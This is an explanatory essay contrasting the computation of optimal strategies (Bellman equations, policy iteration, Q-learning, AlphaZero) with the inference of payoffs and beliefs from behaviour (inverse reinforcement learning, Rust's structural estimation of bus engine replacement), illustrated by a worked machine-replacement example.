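# Inferring what decision makers want and believe, and why it differs from computing an optimal strategy

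## What are the two problems, and how do they differ?

In a sequential decision problem, somebody chooses repeatedly, and each choice affects the circumstances of later ones. Examples include managing a warehouse, saving for retirement, driving in traffic and playing chess. Some researchers start from a complete description of such a problem, including what counts as doing well, and compute how to act. Others start from a record of how somebody acted and try to infer what that person wanted and believed.

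Work on computing optimal strategies took shape around 1950, when the mathematician Richard Bellman coined the name dynamic programming for methods that find good decisions by reasoning backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error, builds on the same ideas. Two fields separately developed methods for inferring what decision makers want. Economists developed structural estimation, which fits a model of optimal choice to data on what people did, and computer scientists developed inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrated behaviour to derive a measure of what the demonstrator wanted. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the economic work to the 1980s and the computer science to more than a decade later, and finds that the two fields arrived at very similar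 mathematics.

In *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?*, John Rust (2018) argued that the biggest constraint on progress was the difficulty of inferring what decision problem people and firms face. Computers and algorithms had improved enormously, but Rust could find only a few cases in which they had demonstrably helped people or firms make better decisions. He also knew of no machine-learning algorithm that could build an adequate model of reality without human supervision. Judging his argument requires exact definitions of the two problems, which a very small example can provide.

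### A machine and its owner

Suppose someone owns a machine. In each period the machine is either good or worn, and the owner either keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a good machine costs nothing, but with probability 0.2 it wears out by the next period. Keeping a worn machine costs 1 (in lost output, say), and it stays worn. Replacing the machine costs 3 and gives the owner a good one next period.

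| State | Action | Payoff this period | Chance that the machine is good next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | keep | 0 | 0.8 |
| good | replace | −3 | 1 |
| worn | keep | −1 | 0 |
| worn | replace | −3 | 1 |

The *states* of this problem are good and worn, and its *actions* are keep and replace. The *payoff function*, $r(s,a)$, is how good action $a$ is for the decision maker in state $s$. Machine learning researchers call it the reward and economists call it utility; costs enter as negative numbers. The *environment*, $p(s'|s,a)$, is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This notation assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, which makes the problem a Markov decision process. Rust regards the assumption as fairly harmless, because one can always add information to the state. For example, if old machines wear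 out faster than young ones, the machine's age becomes part of the state.

The *discount factor*, $\beta$, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future payoffs count. Here it is 0.9, so a cost of 3 next period counts as much as a cost of 2.7 now, and a cost of 3 ten periods away counts as much as a cost of about 1.05 now.

A *strategy*, $\pi(a|s)$, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Reinforcement learning calls it a policy. "Replace when worn, otherwise keep" is a strategy, and so is "replace a worn machine half the time". An owner who never randomises has only four to choose from. The value of a strategy is the discounted sum of payoffs that it brings on average, starting from state $s$:

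$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a_0)+\beta\,r(s_1,a_1)+\beta^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\dots\big]$$

The subscripts count periods from now, the strategy $\pi$ supplies the actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that chance may bring.

The assumption that people care about a sum of this form is contested. Rust cites a 2002 survey by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue that found little empirical support for it, and warns that calculations of this kind may maximise the wrong objective.

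Inference also depends heavily on the decision maker's *beliefs*, $b(s'|s,a)$, which are the probabilities they assign to the transitions, right or wrong. The true wear-out rate is 0.2, but the owner may think it is 0.5 and act on that belief. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) defines decision makers as planning with their own version of the environment, while the real one determines what happens to them. Much of economics assumes *rational expectations*, which means that beliefs equal the true probabilities.

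The payoff function, the beliefs (or the environment, when the beliefs match it) and the discount factor make up the *structure* of a decision problem. Rust's definition also includes the actions available in each state, which for this owner are always the same two.

### Computing, inferring and copying

Given a structure, one can ask which strategy is best. This is the *forward problem*, and one can write it as a map from structure to strategy:

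$$\pi=f(r,b,\beta)$$

For the machine, the question is in which states the owner should replace it, given costs of 0, 1 and 3, a wear-out rate of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9. An adviser who wants the owner to do well puts the true wear-out rate into $f$, while someone predicting what the owner will do puts in the rate the owner believes. Either way an answer exists, because a problem with finitely many states and actions always has at least one optimal strategy, and if there are several, they all have the same value (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

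In the *inverse problem*, an observer doesn't have the table, only the owner's logbook covering hundreds of periods: good, keep; good, keep; worn, keep; worn, replace; and so on. From these records, the observer tries to infer what a worn machine costs this owner and how fast the owner expects a good one to wear out. This requires inverting $f$ to get from behaviour back to structure. Rawat and Rust ask whether $f$ can be inverted. Without further restrictions it cannot, since different structures can lead to the same strategy.

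Versions of the inverse problem differ in what the observer knows beforehand and what data the observer sees. In Skalse and Abate's formulation, the observer sees a strategy computed from an unknown payoff function, and may or may not know the environment and discount factor. The observer generally has to know what the states and actions are. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave inverse reinforcement learning its first formal statement in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They offered two algorithms for an observer who knows the entire strategy and a third for one who has seen only a finite set of state-and-action sequences, which they considered the more realistic case. Finite data can leave out some states. If the machine never wore out during the year a logbook covers, the logbook doesn't show what the owner does with a worn machine.

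To run $f$ backwards, the observer must also know which $f$ produced the behaviour. Any method that finds a good strategy solves the forward problem, but the inverse problem depends on how the owner of the logbook actually got from wants and beliefs to actions. Jarrett and colleagues call this procedure, good or flawed, a *planner*, and they define an inverse planner as the map from behaviour back to the parameters behind it. In their framework, the observer fixes some of those parameters by assumption and learns the others from the data. Skalse and Abate use the term behavioural model, and every method of inverse reinforcement learning contains one. The simplest such model assumes that the decision maker chooses optimally.

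A third task, *imitation*, requires neither payoffs nor beliefs. Suppose the machine was worn in 50 periods of the logbook and the owner replaced it in 45 of them. A program that replaces worn machines nine times out of ten will then behave much like the owner. In machine learning, this is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of states and actions, often called behavioural cloning. Rawat and Rust point out that it does not require the observed actions to be optimal. They compare it to what economists call reduced-form work, which summarises behaviour without a theory of its motives.

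Copying someone else's decisions can be a sensible way to get a good strategy. Rust describes a role model who already decides well and whose problem has the same structure as one's own. One can then extrapolate from the role model's decisions and skip dynamic programming, because the role model has in effect already done it. This fails if there is nobody suitable to copy or if the problems differ. For example, an owner who has to pay 6 for a new machine has no particular reason to copy one who pays 3.

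Imitation and inference are easy to confuse because inverse reinforcement learning is often used to imitate. A program infers a payoff function from an expert's behaviour, then trains on that function until it performs like the expert. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes a well-known early case, in which researchers inferred a helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of flight from recorded data and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Skalse and Abate observe that it is not fundamentally important for this purpose whether the inferred preferences are the expert's real ones, so long as they help, but it is crucial when the purpose is to understand somebody. Jarrett and colleagues similarly complain that most of the literature uses the inferred payoff function mainly as a mathematical step towards copying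 the expert. A helicopter that flies well is therefore weak evidence that the inferred preferences are the operator's real ones.

### Two senses of learning

Rust distinguishes two senses of "learning", one for each problem. In the first, a program learns the optimal decision rule by approximating it more and more closely, as chess and Go programs do. In the second, somebody learns the structure of the problem, meaning the decision maker's payoffs and the laws by which states change. Success at the first does not imply any ability to do the second.

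Rust draws the distinction while discussing advice, calling the decision maker who wants help the "actor" and the adviser, who is presumably better at solving the problem, the "critic". Rust borrows the terms loosely from reinforcement learning, where the critic is the part of an algorithm that estimates the value of the current strategy and the actor is the part that improves the strategy. The adviser has to learn what the decision maker wants and believes before learning the optimal strategy, because an optimal solution for the wrong objective is, in Rust's phrase, like "the right answer to the wrong question".

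Rust expects individuals and firms to have difficulty understanding their own decision problems, and thinks they may be unable to tell an outside adviser exactly what they are trying to maximise. In the version published under the same title in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Rust (2019) identifies the "fuzziness" of real decision problems as a key obstacle.

One of Rust's cases, from work by Cho and colleagues, shows the two roles at a hotel. The revenue manager received recommended room prices from a commercial pricing system and usually followed them. Occasionally the system recommended something unreasonable, such as unusually high prices for August, a slow month at that hotel, and the manager overrode it. The system kept repeating the mistake until the manager called the pricing company and asked for an adjustment. Rust doesn't say why the system made the mistake, but a wrong estimate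 of August demand would explain it, and more computation using that estimate would not have corrected the price.

An adviser might learn the structure from the outside through structural estimation. The economist searches for the structure whose optimal strategy comes closest to what the actor did, which Rust describes as an "inversion operation" on observed behaviour. But this usually presumes that the actor already behaves optimally, and such an actor has no use for an adviser. If an owner keeps a worn machine running for years, the adviser can conclude either that a worn machine costs this owner very little, in which case there is nothing to correct, or that the owner is making an expensive mistake.

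Rust suggests a way around this problem for firms. The adviser assumes that the firm wants to maximise expected discounted profit and has rational expectations, estimates the firm's existing strategy without assuming it is optimal, and uses further data to estimate demand and costs. Simulations can then show how much the firm would gain by switching to the computed strategy. The method works because the adviser assumes the firm's objective. Such an assumption is much less plausible for a private person, because no income statement records what that person wants to maximise.

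Rust's second sense of learning also combines things that are not equally hard to learn. Anyone who observes enough machines can estimate how fast they wear out without knowing anything about their owners. What a breakdown means to the owner and what the owner expects are harder to learn because they are facts about a person. A claim that algorithms cannot learn "the structure" might therefore be true of the payoffs but false of the environment.

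### Checking the answer

Anyone can score a proposed strategy for the machine within minutes. Never replacing a worn machine costs 1 in every period for ever, and $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$, so the strategy's value is −10. Starting from a good machine, its value $V$ satisfies $V=0.9\,(0.8V+0.2\times(-10))$, which gives about −6.43. Any other strategy can be scored from the same two starting points and compared. When the arithmetic is too long, simulation can estimate the values, and a program in training can repeat the comparison millions of times, but all of these methods require the payoff function.

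Suppose instead that an observer studies the logbook and concludes that keeping a worn machine costs the owner 2. Nobody can calculate a score for that claim from the logbook. The observer can show that a cost of 2 fits the recorded behaviour, but the observer chose 2 because it fits, and other costs may fit as well.

Arora and Doshi review the measures of accuracy that researchers have tried. Measuring the distance between inferred and true payoffs is misleading because, for example, doubling every payoff doesn't change the optimal strategy. Comparing the strategy that follows from the inferred payoffs with the decision maker's own is more relevant, but a difference in a single state may look small and still be ruinous. Another measure, the inverse learning error, is the difference in value between the two strategies, but computing it requires the true payoff function, which the observer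 doesn't have.

In benchmarks, researchers know the true payoffs because they wrote them. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) names the lack of direct validation of inferred payoffs as a key limitation of earlier work. It addresses this by training new agents on the inferred payoff function, then scoring them with the benchmark's own. This does test the method, but the test can be coarse. In the poker experiments, the agents trained against an opponent who played at random, and even a player who always raises can expect to win money against such an opponent.

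*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which introduced a distance between payoff functions called EPIC, acknowledges that an inferred payoff function can rarely be compared with the true one outside benchmarks. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that people infer payoff functions precisely when they cannot write the true one down, so a good EPIC score reveals little about accuracy in the real world.

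The same difficulty affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on a payoff function inferred from people's judgements of their outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that developers usually evaluate the inferred function indirectly, by training a system on it and examining the system's outputs. This check relies on human approval, which was also the training signal, so it is likely to repeat errors made in training.

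An independent check needs evidence other than the behaviour already used. Rust suggests asking decision makers directly about their preferences and beliefs, which would help with the machine's owner if the owner knows what a worn machine costs. But Rust doubts that people can say exactly what they are trying to maximise.

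## What must a machine be given to find a near-optimal strategy?

In the forward problem, an owner who knows the payoffs and the wear-out rate could score all four strategies for the machine by hand and pick the best. But with two actions, each extra state doubles the number of strategies, so a problem with 20 states has more than a million. Practical methods therefore work state by state instead of comparing whole strategies.

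### Solving the machine problem exactly

Let $V(s)$ be the value of the best possible strategy, starting from state $s$. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The expression in brackets, usually written $Q(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally from the next period on. For a worn machine, the owner compares $-1+0.9\,V(\text{worn})$ for keeping it with $-3+0.9\,V(\text{good})$ for replacing it. Someone who knew $V$ would only have to look one period ahead, because $V$ already accounts for all later periods. But $V$ appears on both sides of the equation.

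One way to find $V$ is to guess it, put the guess into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess and repeat. If the first guess is zero in both states, keeping a worn machine looks better for the first three rounds, and replacing it looks better in the fourth. After three rounds the guess covers only three periods, too few for a new machine to earn back its price. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor $\beta$. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), cutting the error to a hundredth of its original size takes 44 rounds when $\beta$ is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99.

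*Policy iteration*, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, usually needs far fewer rounds. It alternates between two steps. The evaluation step calculates the value of the current strategy in every state. The improvement step uses those values to compute $Q$ for every action and switches to the best action in each state. If the improvement step changes nothing, the current strategy is optimal.

Suppose the owner starts with "never replace", whose values are −6.43 for a good machine and −10 for a worn one. Replacing either machine would give $-3+0.9\times(-6.43)$, or about −8.79. That is worse than −6.43, so the owner should go on keeping a good machine, but it is better than −10, so the owner should replace a worn one. The values of this new strategy satisfy two equations:

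$$V(\text{good})=0.9\,\big[0.8\,V(\text{good})+0.2\,V(\text{worn})\big],\qquad V(\text{worn})=-3+0.9\,V(\text{good})$$

The solution is −4.58 for a good machine and −7.12 for a worn one. A second improvement step then compares the actions again:

| State | Value of keeping | Value of replacing |
|---|---|---|
| good | −4.58 | −7.12 |
| worn | −7.41 | −7.12 |

Keeping a good machine and replacing a worn one are still the better choices, so the calculation stops. This strategy is optimal, although replacing a worn machine is better than keeping it by only 0.29.

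Policy iteration always ends at an optimal strategy, because each round produces a strictly better strategy until none exists, and the number of strategies is finite. In a standard model of economic growth with 1,000 states, Rawat needed 11 rounds of policy iteration, against 567 rounds of repeated guessing. Each round of policy iteration takes more work, because its evaluation step solves one equation per state. Both methods need the complete table of payoffs and transition probabilities before they start.

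### Learning by trial and error

*Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does without the transition probabilities. The program keeps an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. Whenever it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a payoff $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates one estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\beta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

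The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which combines the payoff just received with the current estimate of what will follow. The step size $\alpha$ determines how much of the gap the program closes.

Suppose all four estimates for the machine start at 0 and the step size is 0.5. The program keeps a worn machine, receives −1 and finds the machine still worn, so its estimate for keeping a worn machine falls to −0.5. Next it replaces the machine and receives −3, so its estimate for replacing a worn machine falls to −1.5. With enough practice and a shrinking step size, the estimates approach the four numbers in the table above. The program doesn't need to be given the 0.2 probability that a good machine wears out, because about a fifth of its attempts to keep one will end with a worn machine, and the averages reflect this.

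John Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that the estimates converge to the right values under two conditions. The step sizes must shrink at a rate that makes their sum infinite and the sum of their squares finite, as with $1/t$. The program must also try every action in every state infinitely often, including actions that look bad. A common solution is to pick a random action with some small probability. In the machine example, the program will then occasionally pay 3 to replace a machine that works well, which costs real money in a workshop but not in a simulation.

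Researchers call Q-learning "model-free", meaning that nobody has to write down the transition probabilities and the program does not plan with them. Rawat points out that such a program may still practise in a simulator that contains a complete model of the environment, and most do. Somebody or something also has to supply the payoff $r$ after every step, because the update uses it. A meter can measure the output lost to a worn machine, but if the wear also disturbs the owner's peace of mind, someone has to put a number on that before the program can learn to account for it.

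### The curse of dimensionality

Planning for one two-state machine is easy, but a firm with ten such machines and only one mechanic has to plan for all of them together. The joint problem has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ states, and with thirty machines it has more than a billion. Bellman called this growth the *curse of dimensionality*. According to Rawat and Rust, the evaluation step of policy iteration takes roughly the cube of the number of states in operations, so ten times as many states means about a thousand times as much work.

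Rawat illustrates the problem with a simulated bus fleet in which each engine has one of six mileage levels. The software could solve the problem exactly for up to five buses but not for six, which have 46,656 joint states. A version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network came within 1% of the optimum for up to five buses. It also produced a strategy for six, but there was no exact answer to compare it with. The five-bus limit is partly due to the software, because mileage rises by a fixed amount each period and a program written to exploit that could solve the problem exactly for more buses.

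For problems with continuous quantities, such as wealth or temperature, there is a limit that no software can avoid. Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 that in the worst case the work required by any algorithm grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2d_s+d_c}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, $d_s$ the number of continuous state variables and $d_c$ the number of continuous choice variables. With three state variables and one choice variable, halving the permitted error multiplies this bound by $2^7=128$. Some classes of problem escape. Rust proved in 1997 that random sampling can break the curse when there are only finitely many actions, although how widely that result applies is still under debate. Neural networks can represent $V$ with relatively few numbers, but finding the best numbers is a hard search in its own right.

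All of these difficulties are computational. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine everything about its roughly $10^{47}$ positions. A computer with unlimited time and memory could solve the game from the rules alone by working backwards from the final positions. The same computer would not help an observer who has only the owner's logbook, because the observer lacks information.

### AlphaZero

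AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how well approximation can work when the structure is known. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that they gave the program "perfect knowledge of the game rules", so it could work out which moves were legal, what position each would lead to, when a game was over and who had won. A win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. They gave the program no human games and no advice on strategy.

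AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before moving, the program uses the rules to explore possible continuations, guided by the network, and this search generally finds better moves than the network alone would. After the game, training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next search. This is an approximate form of policy iteration, in which the search improves the policy and game results are used to evaluate it.

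AlphaZero's network started with random settings and learned chess in nine hours from 44 million games against itself, generated on 5,000 specialised processors. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after 300,000 training steps. (Rust mentions over 300,000 games, but the figure refers to training steps.) In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none. Separate copies of the same algorithm learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that such a program could be both general and strong.

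The rules specify everything in the environment except the opponent's behaviour, so self-play uses a copy of the program as the opponent. This doesn't guarantee an optimal strategy. Rust notes that training against copies may cycle through the same strategies, and that someone might train a later program to exploit AlphaZero's weaknesses. AlphaZero's play is superhuman, but nobody has measured how far it is from perfect, because perfect play from the opening position is unknown.

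DeepMind's next program, MuZero, did not use the game's rules to plan. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that MuZero learns its own model, which predicts payoffs, values and good moves. The model's internal states need not resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games. But it still had a working game to practise on and observed payoffs, which were the result at the end of a board game or points during a video game. A program can therefore learn an unknown environment well enough to plan in it, provided it keeps observing payoffs.

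### What the game programs estimated

Earlier game programs learned from people, so they might seem to have already solved the inverse problem. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017) argues that three of them used methods equivalent to those of economists.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, rated positions by adding up features of the board, weighted by 8,150 adjustable numbers. Engineers and chess experts set these weights by hand, which economists would call calibration. The shogi program Bonanza had 50 million weights, far too many to set by hand, so its developer, Kunihito Hoki, fitted them to about 5 million moves from professional games. Igami finds this almost identical to the structural estimation Rust used in 1987. Rust used a record of engine replacements to infer the preferences of Harold Zurcher, who ran the city buses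 in Madison, Wisconsin.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo, its 2016 Go program, in two stages. First, a network learned to predict human moves from 160,000 online games, and it predicted 55.7% of moves correctly in games it had not seen. After improving through self-play, the program generated 30 million positions labelled with the eventual winner, and a second network learned to predict the winner from the position. Economists also have two-stage methods, which first estimate how people choose and then use simulation to infer the values behind those choices.

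The methods are equivalent, but they estimate different quantities. In Igami's formal description of the games, the rules fix both the transitions and the payoffs of 1, −1 and 0. The developers estimated the value of positions and, in AlphaGo's case, the strategy of human players. Rust had to infer what engine trouble cost Zurcher, whereas Hoki could assume that shogi professionals wanted to win. Estimating the value of a position saves computation, since that value already follows from the rules, but no rules determine what Zurcher wanted.

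The econometrician Whitney Newey, discussing the paper at a conference, raised the related concern that methods that predict well do not necessarily estimate the quantities of interest well (*Discussion of Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, 2018). He added that most structural estimation deals with much smaller state spaces than Go but more complicated objectives.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, was trained without any human games, so human data is not necessary for playing well, though it may still be useful. Igami attributes much of AlphaGo Zero's advantage to its larger network and cautions against judging the value of human data from this result.

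### The simulator circle

In chess, a simulator is easy to build and perfectly accurate. Rust argues that most real decisions offer nothing of the kind. Reinforcement learning needs thousands to millions of attempts, and few people or firms make that many decisions. They are also unlikely to follow the advice of a half-trained program while it learns from its mistakes. Training therefore has to take place offline, in a simulator, but building a realistic simulator requires the structure of the problem, which is exactly what is missing. Rust calls this the "catch-22 and Achilles heel" of applying reinforcement learning to real problems, and believes that human understanding is necessary to escape it. (Whether machine learning could build the simulator itself is a further question.)

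A simulator can be the problem itself, as in chess, or a stand-in for the real problem, as with a simulated workshop. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) draws this useful distinction in its title. Suppose a programmer builds a simulator of the machine with a wear-out rate of 0.5 instead of the real 0.2. In the simulator, new machines break down so quickly that they aren't worth buying, so the program correctly learns never to replace the machine. An owner who follows this strategy with the real machine, starting when it is in good condition, gets a value of −6.43 instead of −4.58.

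The circle is easier to break for the environment than for the payoffs, because records of what happened can correct a simulator or replace it. Rawat describes how the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi used past trips to estimate what a driver could expect to earn from each place and time of day. Assigning rides with these estimates raised drivers' total income by 0.5 to 2% in tests. China Lodging Group, a budget hotel chain, let a program learn discount levels from live bookings. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% relative to a statistical comparison group, although only five hotels used the program. Alibaba's shopping site Tmall had no accurate simulator of its customers, so its developers first trained a pricing program on past decisions by human specialists and then deployed it in the live market.

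In all three cases, the payoff was money that the company already recorded, but people still had to decide which figure to use. The Tmall team rewarded the program for increases in revenue per visitor, because total revenue also depends on the number of visitors.

These results qualify Rust's 2018 remark that he knew of no real-world success comparable to the board games. They don't overturn it, since in March 2026 Rawat still described such deployments as exceptional cases that required a lot of specialised engineering. Even a good simulator does not guarantee success. In a comparison of inventory methods, reinforcement learning cost 1.2% more than a classical ordering rule in supply chains with two stages and 12.3% more with four. With six stages, it failed to converge.

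Robotics has moved further, partly because engineers can simulate physics much better than customer behavior. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes photorealistic simulators for self-driving cars and highlights RoboBallet, a system that plans collision-free movements for several robots in a crowded workspace in real time. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) examines how robots can keep learning after they leave the simulator.

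Reinforcement learning has also become a standard part of training language models, which Rust's remark did not anticipate. Developers use it on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers. For tasks that a program can't grade, they often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which requires first solving a version of the inverse problem.

Rawat's field cases all concern firms. For private individuals, Rust found only one definite example of dynamic programming improving decisions, a financial planning program called MaxiFi, developed by the economist Laurence Kotlikoff. The program gets much of the problem's structure from its customers, who state the maximum age they want to plan for, when they would like to retire and how they would like their spending to change over their lives. It then computes a plan from their answers. More than 100,000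 people have used it, but nobody has yet established whether they end up better off, and Rust is unsure how anyone would measure that.

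## How are payoffs inferred from behaviour?

MaxiFi's customers state what they want, but an observer who can't ask people has to work from a record of what they did. Such records rarely match optimal behaviour. The best strategy for the machine is to replace it whenever it is worn, but the owner's logbook contains "worn, keep" as well as "worn, replace". If replacing is even slightly better, an optimal owner never keeps a worn machine, so one "worn, keep" entry rules out that payoff function. If the two actions are exactly equal in value, any mixture of them is optimal, so how often the owner chose each one carries no information about the payoffs.

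Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher's records of engine replacements in Madison. In a simple model where Zurcher looks only at mileage, the optimal strategy is to replace an engine once it passes a fixed threshold. That model can't explain the records, which show that he replaced some engines after 82,400 miles and others after 387,300. Shum's *Lecture notes* on the study give an example in which two buses have both run 20,000 miles and Zurcher replaces the engine in only one of them.

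Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things about each bus that were missing from the records. An economist could also solve the model first and then add random errors to its predictions, but Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because it describes someone who plans optimally and then departs from the plan at random.

### Two routes to the softmax rule

In Rust's model, the payoff of an action is $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a *payoff shock* that the decision maker sees but the observer doesn't. For example, a failed component might lower the payoff of keeping an engine, and a workshop with no free bay might lower the payoff of replacing it. Zurcher always picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $Q$ is again the value of taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards, but his choices look random to an observer who can't see the shocks.

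To turn this into probabilities, the observer has to assume a distribution for the shocks. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail, with independent draws for every action and period. The probability of each action is then

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

Machine learning researchers call this the *softmax* rule and economists call it the multinomial logit. The number $\sigma$ sets the size of the shocks. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the decision maker almost always takes the action with the highest $Q$, and as it grows, all actions become equally likely.

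The decision maker also expects shocks in future periods and plans to take advantage of them. This changes the Bellman equation to

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}b(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_{a}\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$$

where $b$ stands for the decision maker's beliefs and $V(s)$ is the value of a state before its shocks are known. Suppose the machine's owner has correct beliefs, the usual costs of 1 and 3, and shocks with $\sigma=1$. The owner then replaces 42% of worn machines and 6.5% of good ones. Without shocks, replacing a worn machine was better by 0.29. With them it is worse by 0.32 on average, because the owner can keep the worn machine for now and wait for a convenient moment to replace it.

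Machine learning researchers derived the same rule without hidden shocks. They let the decision maker randomise, and add a bonus of $\sigma H$ to each period's payoff. $H$ is the *entropy* of the choice, $-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, which measures how unpredictable it is. A choice made with certainty has entropy 0, and an even choice between two actions has entropy 0.69. When the probabilities are optimal, $Q(s,a)-\sigma\log\pi(a|s)$ is the same for every action, since otherwise the decision maker could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. Solving for $\pi$ gives the softmax rule.

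Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models have the same Bellman equation and strategy when the shocks average zero and their scale matches the weight on entropy. No amount of recorded behaviour can then show which model is right.

Neither the entropy term nor the Gumbel shocks are convincing as psychology. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own strategies. It is more plausible that precise decisions take effort. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, show that the entropy term also follows from a penalty on the effort of processing information, which rises as behaviour moves away from uniformly random choice. The Gumbel distribution is used mainly for convenience, because normally distributed shocks would be just as natural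 but don't lead to a simple formula.

### From frequencies to values

Taking logarithms of the softmax rule turns it around:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)}=\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')}{\sigma}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and an owner replaces worn machines 73% of the time. The odds of replacement are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so replacing a worn machine is better than keeping it by about 1 payoff unit. At 90% the advantage would be about 2.2, and at 50% it would be zero.

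Behaviour reveals only the ratio on the right-hand side. If $\sigma$ were 2, the same 73% would imply an advantage of 2. The observer therefore has to set the scale by convention or find it from other information, such as a price. The formula also gives differences in $Q$, which combines an action's payoff with the value of what follows, so the observer still has to separate the two.

How often people choose an action measures the strength of their preference only if they choose much worse actions less often than slightly worse ones. Some early work on inverse reinforcement learning instead assumed that the decision maker intends the best action but sometimes takes a random one by mistake. Under that assumption, doubling every payoff doesn't change the predicted behaviour, and a slightly inferior action is as rare as a disastrous one.

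O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of noise in simulations of an agent moving around a five-by-five grid. One type of cell had a true payoff of 0.95, on a scale from −1 to 1. With 1,000 observations and payoff shocks, an early machine-learning algorithm estimated this payoff at 0.93 on average over 20 trials. With random slips, the same algorithm averaged 0.58, and its estimates varied greatly between trials, even though it used the correct slip rate.

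### Harold Zurcher's buses

Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings and maintenance records for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. The main estimates use the 104 newest buses, with 8,156 monthly observations. Each month Zurcher either kept an engine or replaced it. The state was the engine's mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Rust wanted to know how Zurcher thought operating costs rose with mileage. These costs included the lost goodwill of passengers stranded by a breakdown, which doesn't appear in any accounts.

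Rust's method, the *nested fixed point algorithm*, works as follows:

1. Estimate from the odometer readings how quickly mileage accumulates, and treat these probabilities as Zurcher's beliefs.
2. Guess the cost of a replacement and the rate at which operating costs rise with mileage.
3. Solve the Bellman equation for this guess, which gives $Q$ for both actions at every mileage.
4. Use the softmax rule to calculate the probability of each decision that Zurcher made. Multiply these together to get the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the whole record under this guess.
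5. Adjust the guess to raise the likelihood, and return to step 3 until no adjustment raises it further.

Step 3 is a complete forward problem, and the algorithm solves it again for every guess. On Rust's IBM PC, each round took about four minutes, including one minute for the forward problem.

The method needs many assumptions. Rust assumed that Zurcher minimised expected discounted costs and had correct beliefs about mileage. He fixed the discount factor at 0.9999, assumed that operating costs rose linearly with mileage, and measured these costs relative to those of a new engine. He also assumed that the shocks were Gumbel-distributed and that, given the mileage, one month's shocks did not depend on the last month's. He then had to estimate only the replacement cost and the slope of the operating-cost line from the record.

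| | Newer buses (bought 1979–83) | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost of replacing an engine | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Average mileage at replacement | 200,000 (1979 buses only) | 257,000 |
| Inferred rise in monthly operating cost per 5,000 miles | $3.75 | $1.70 |

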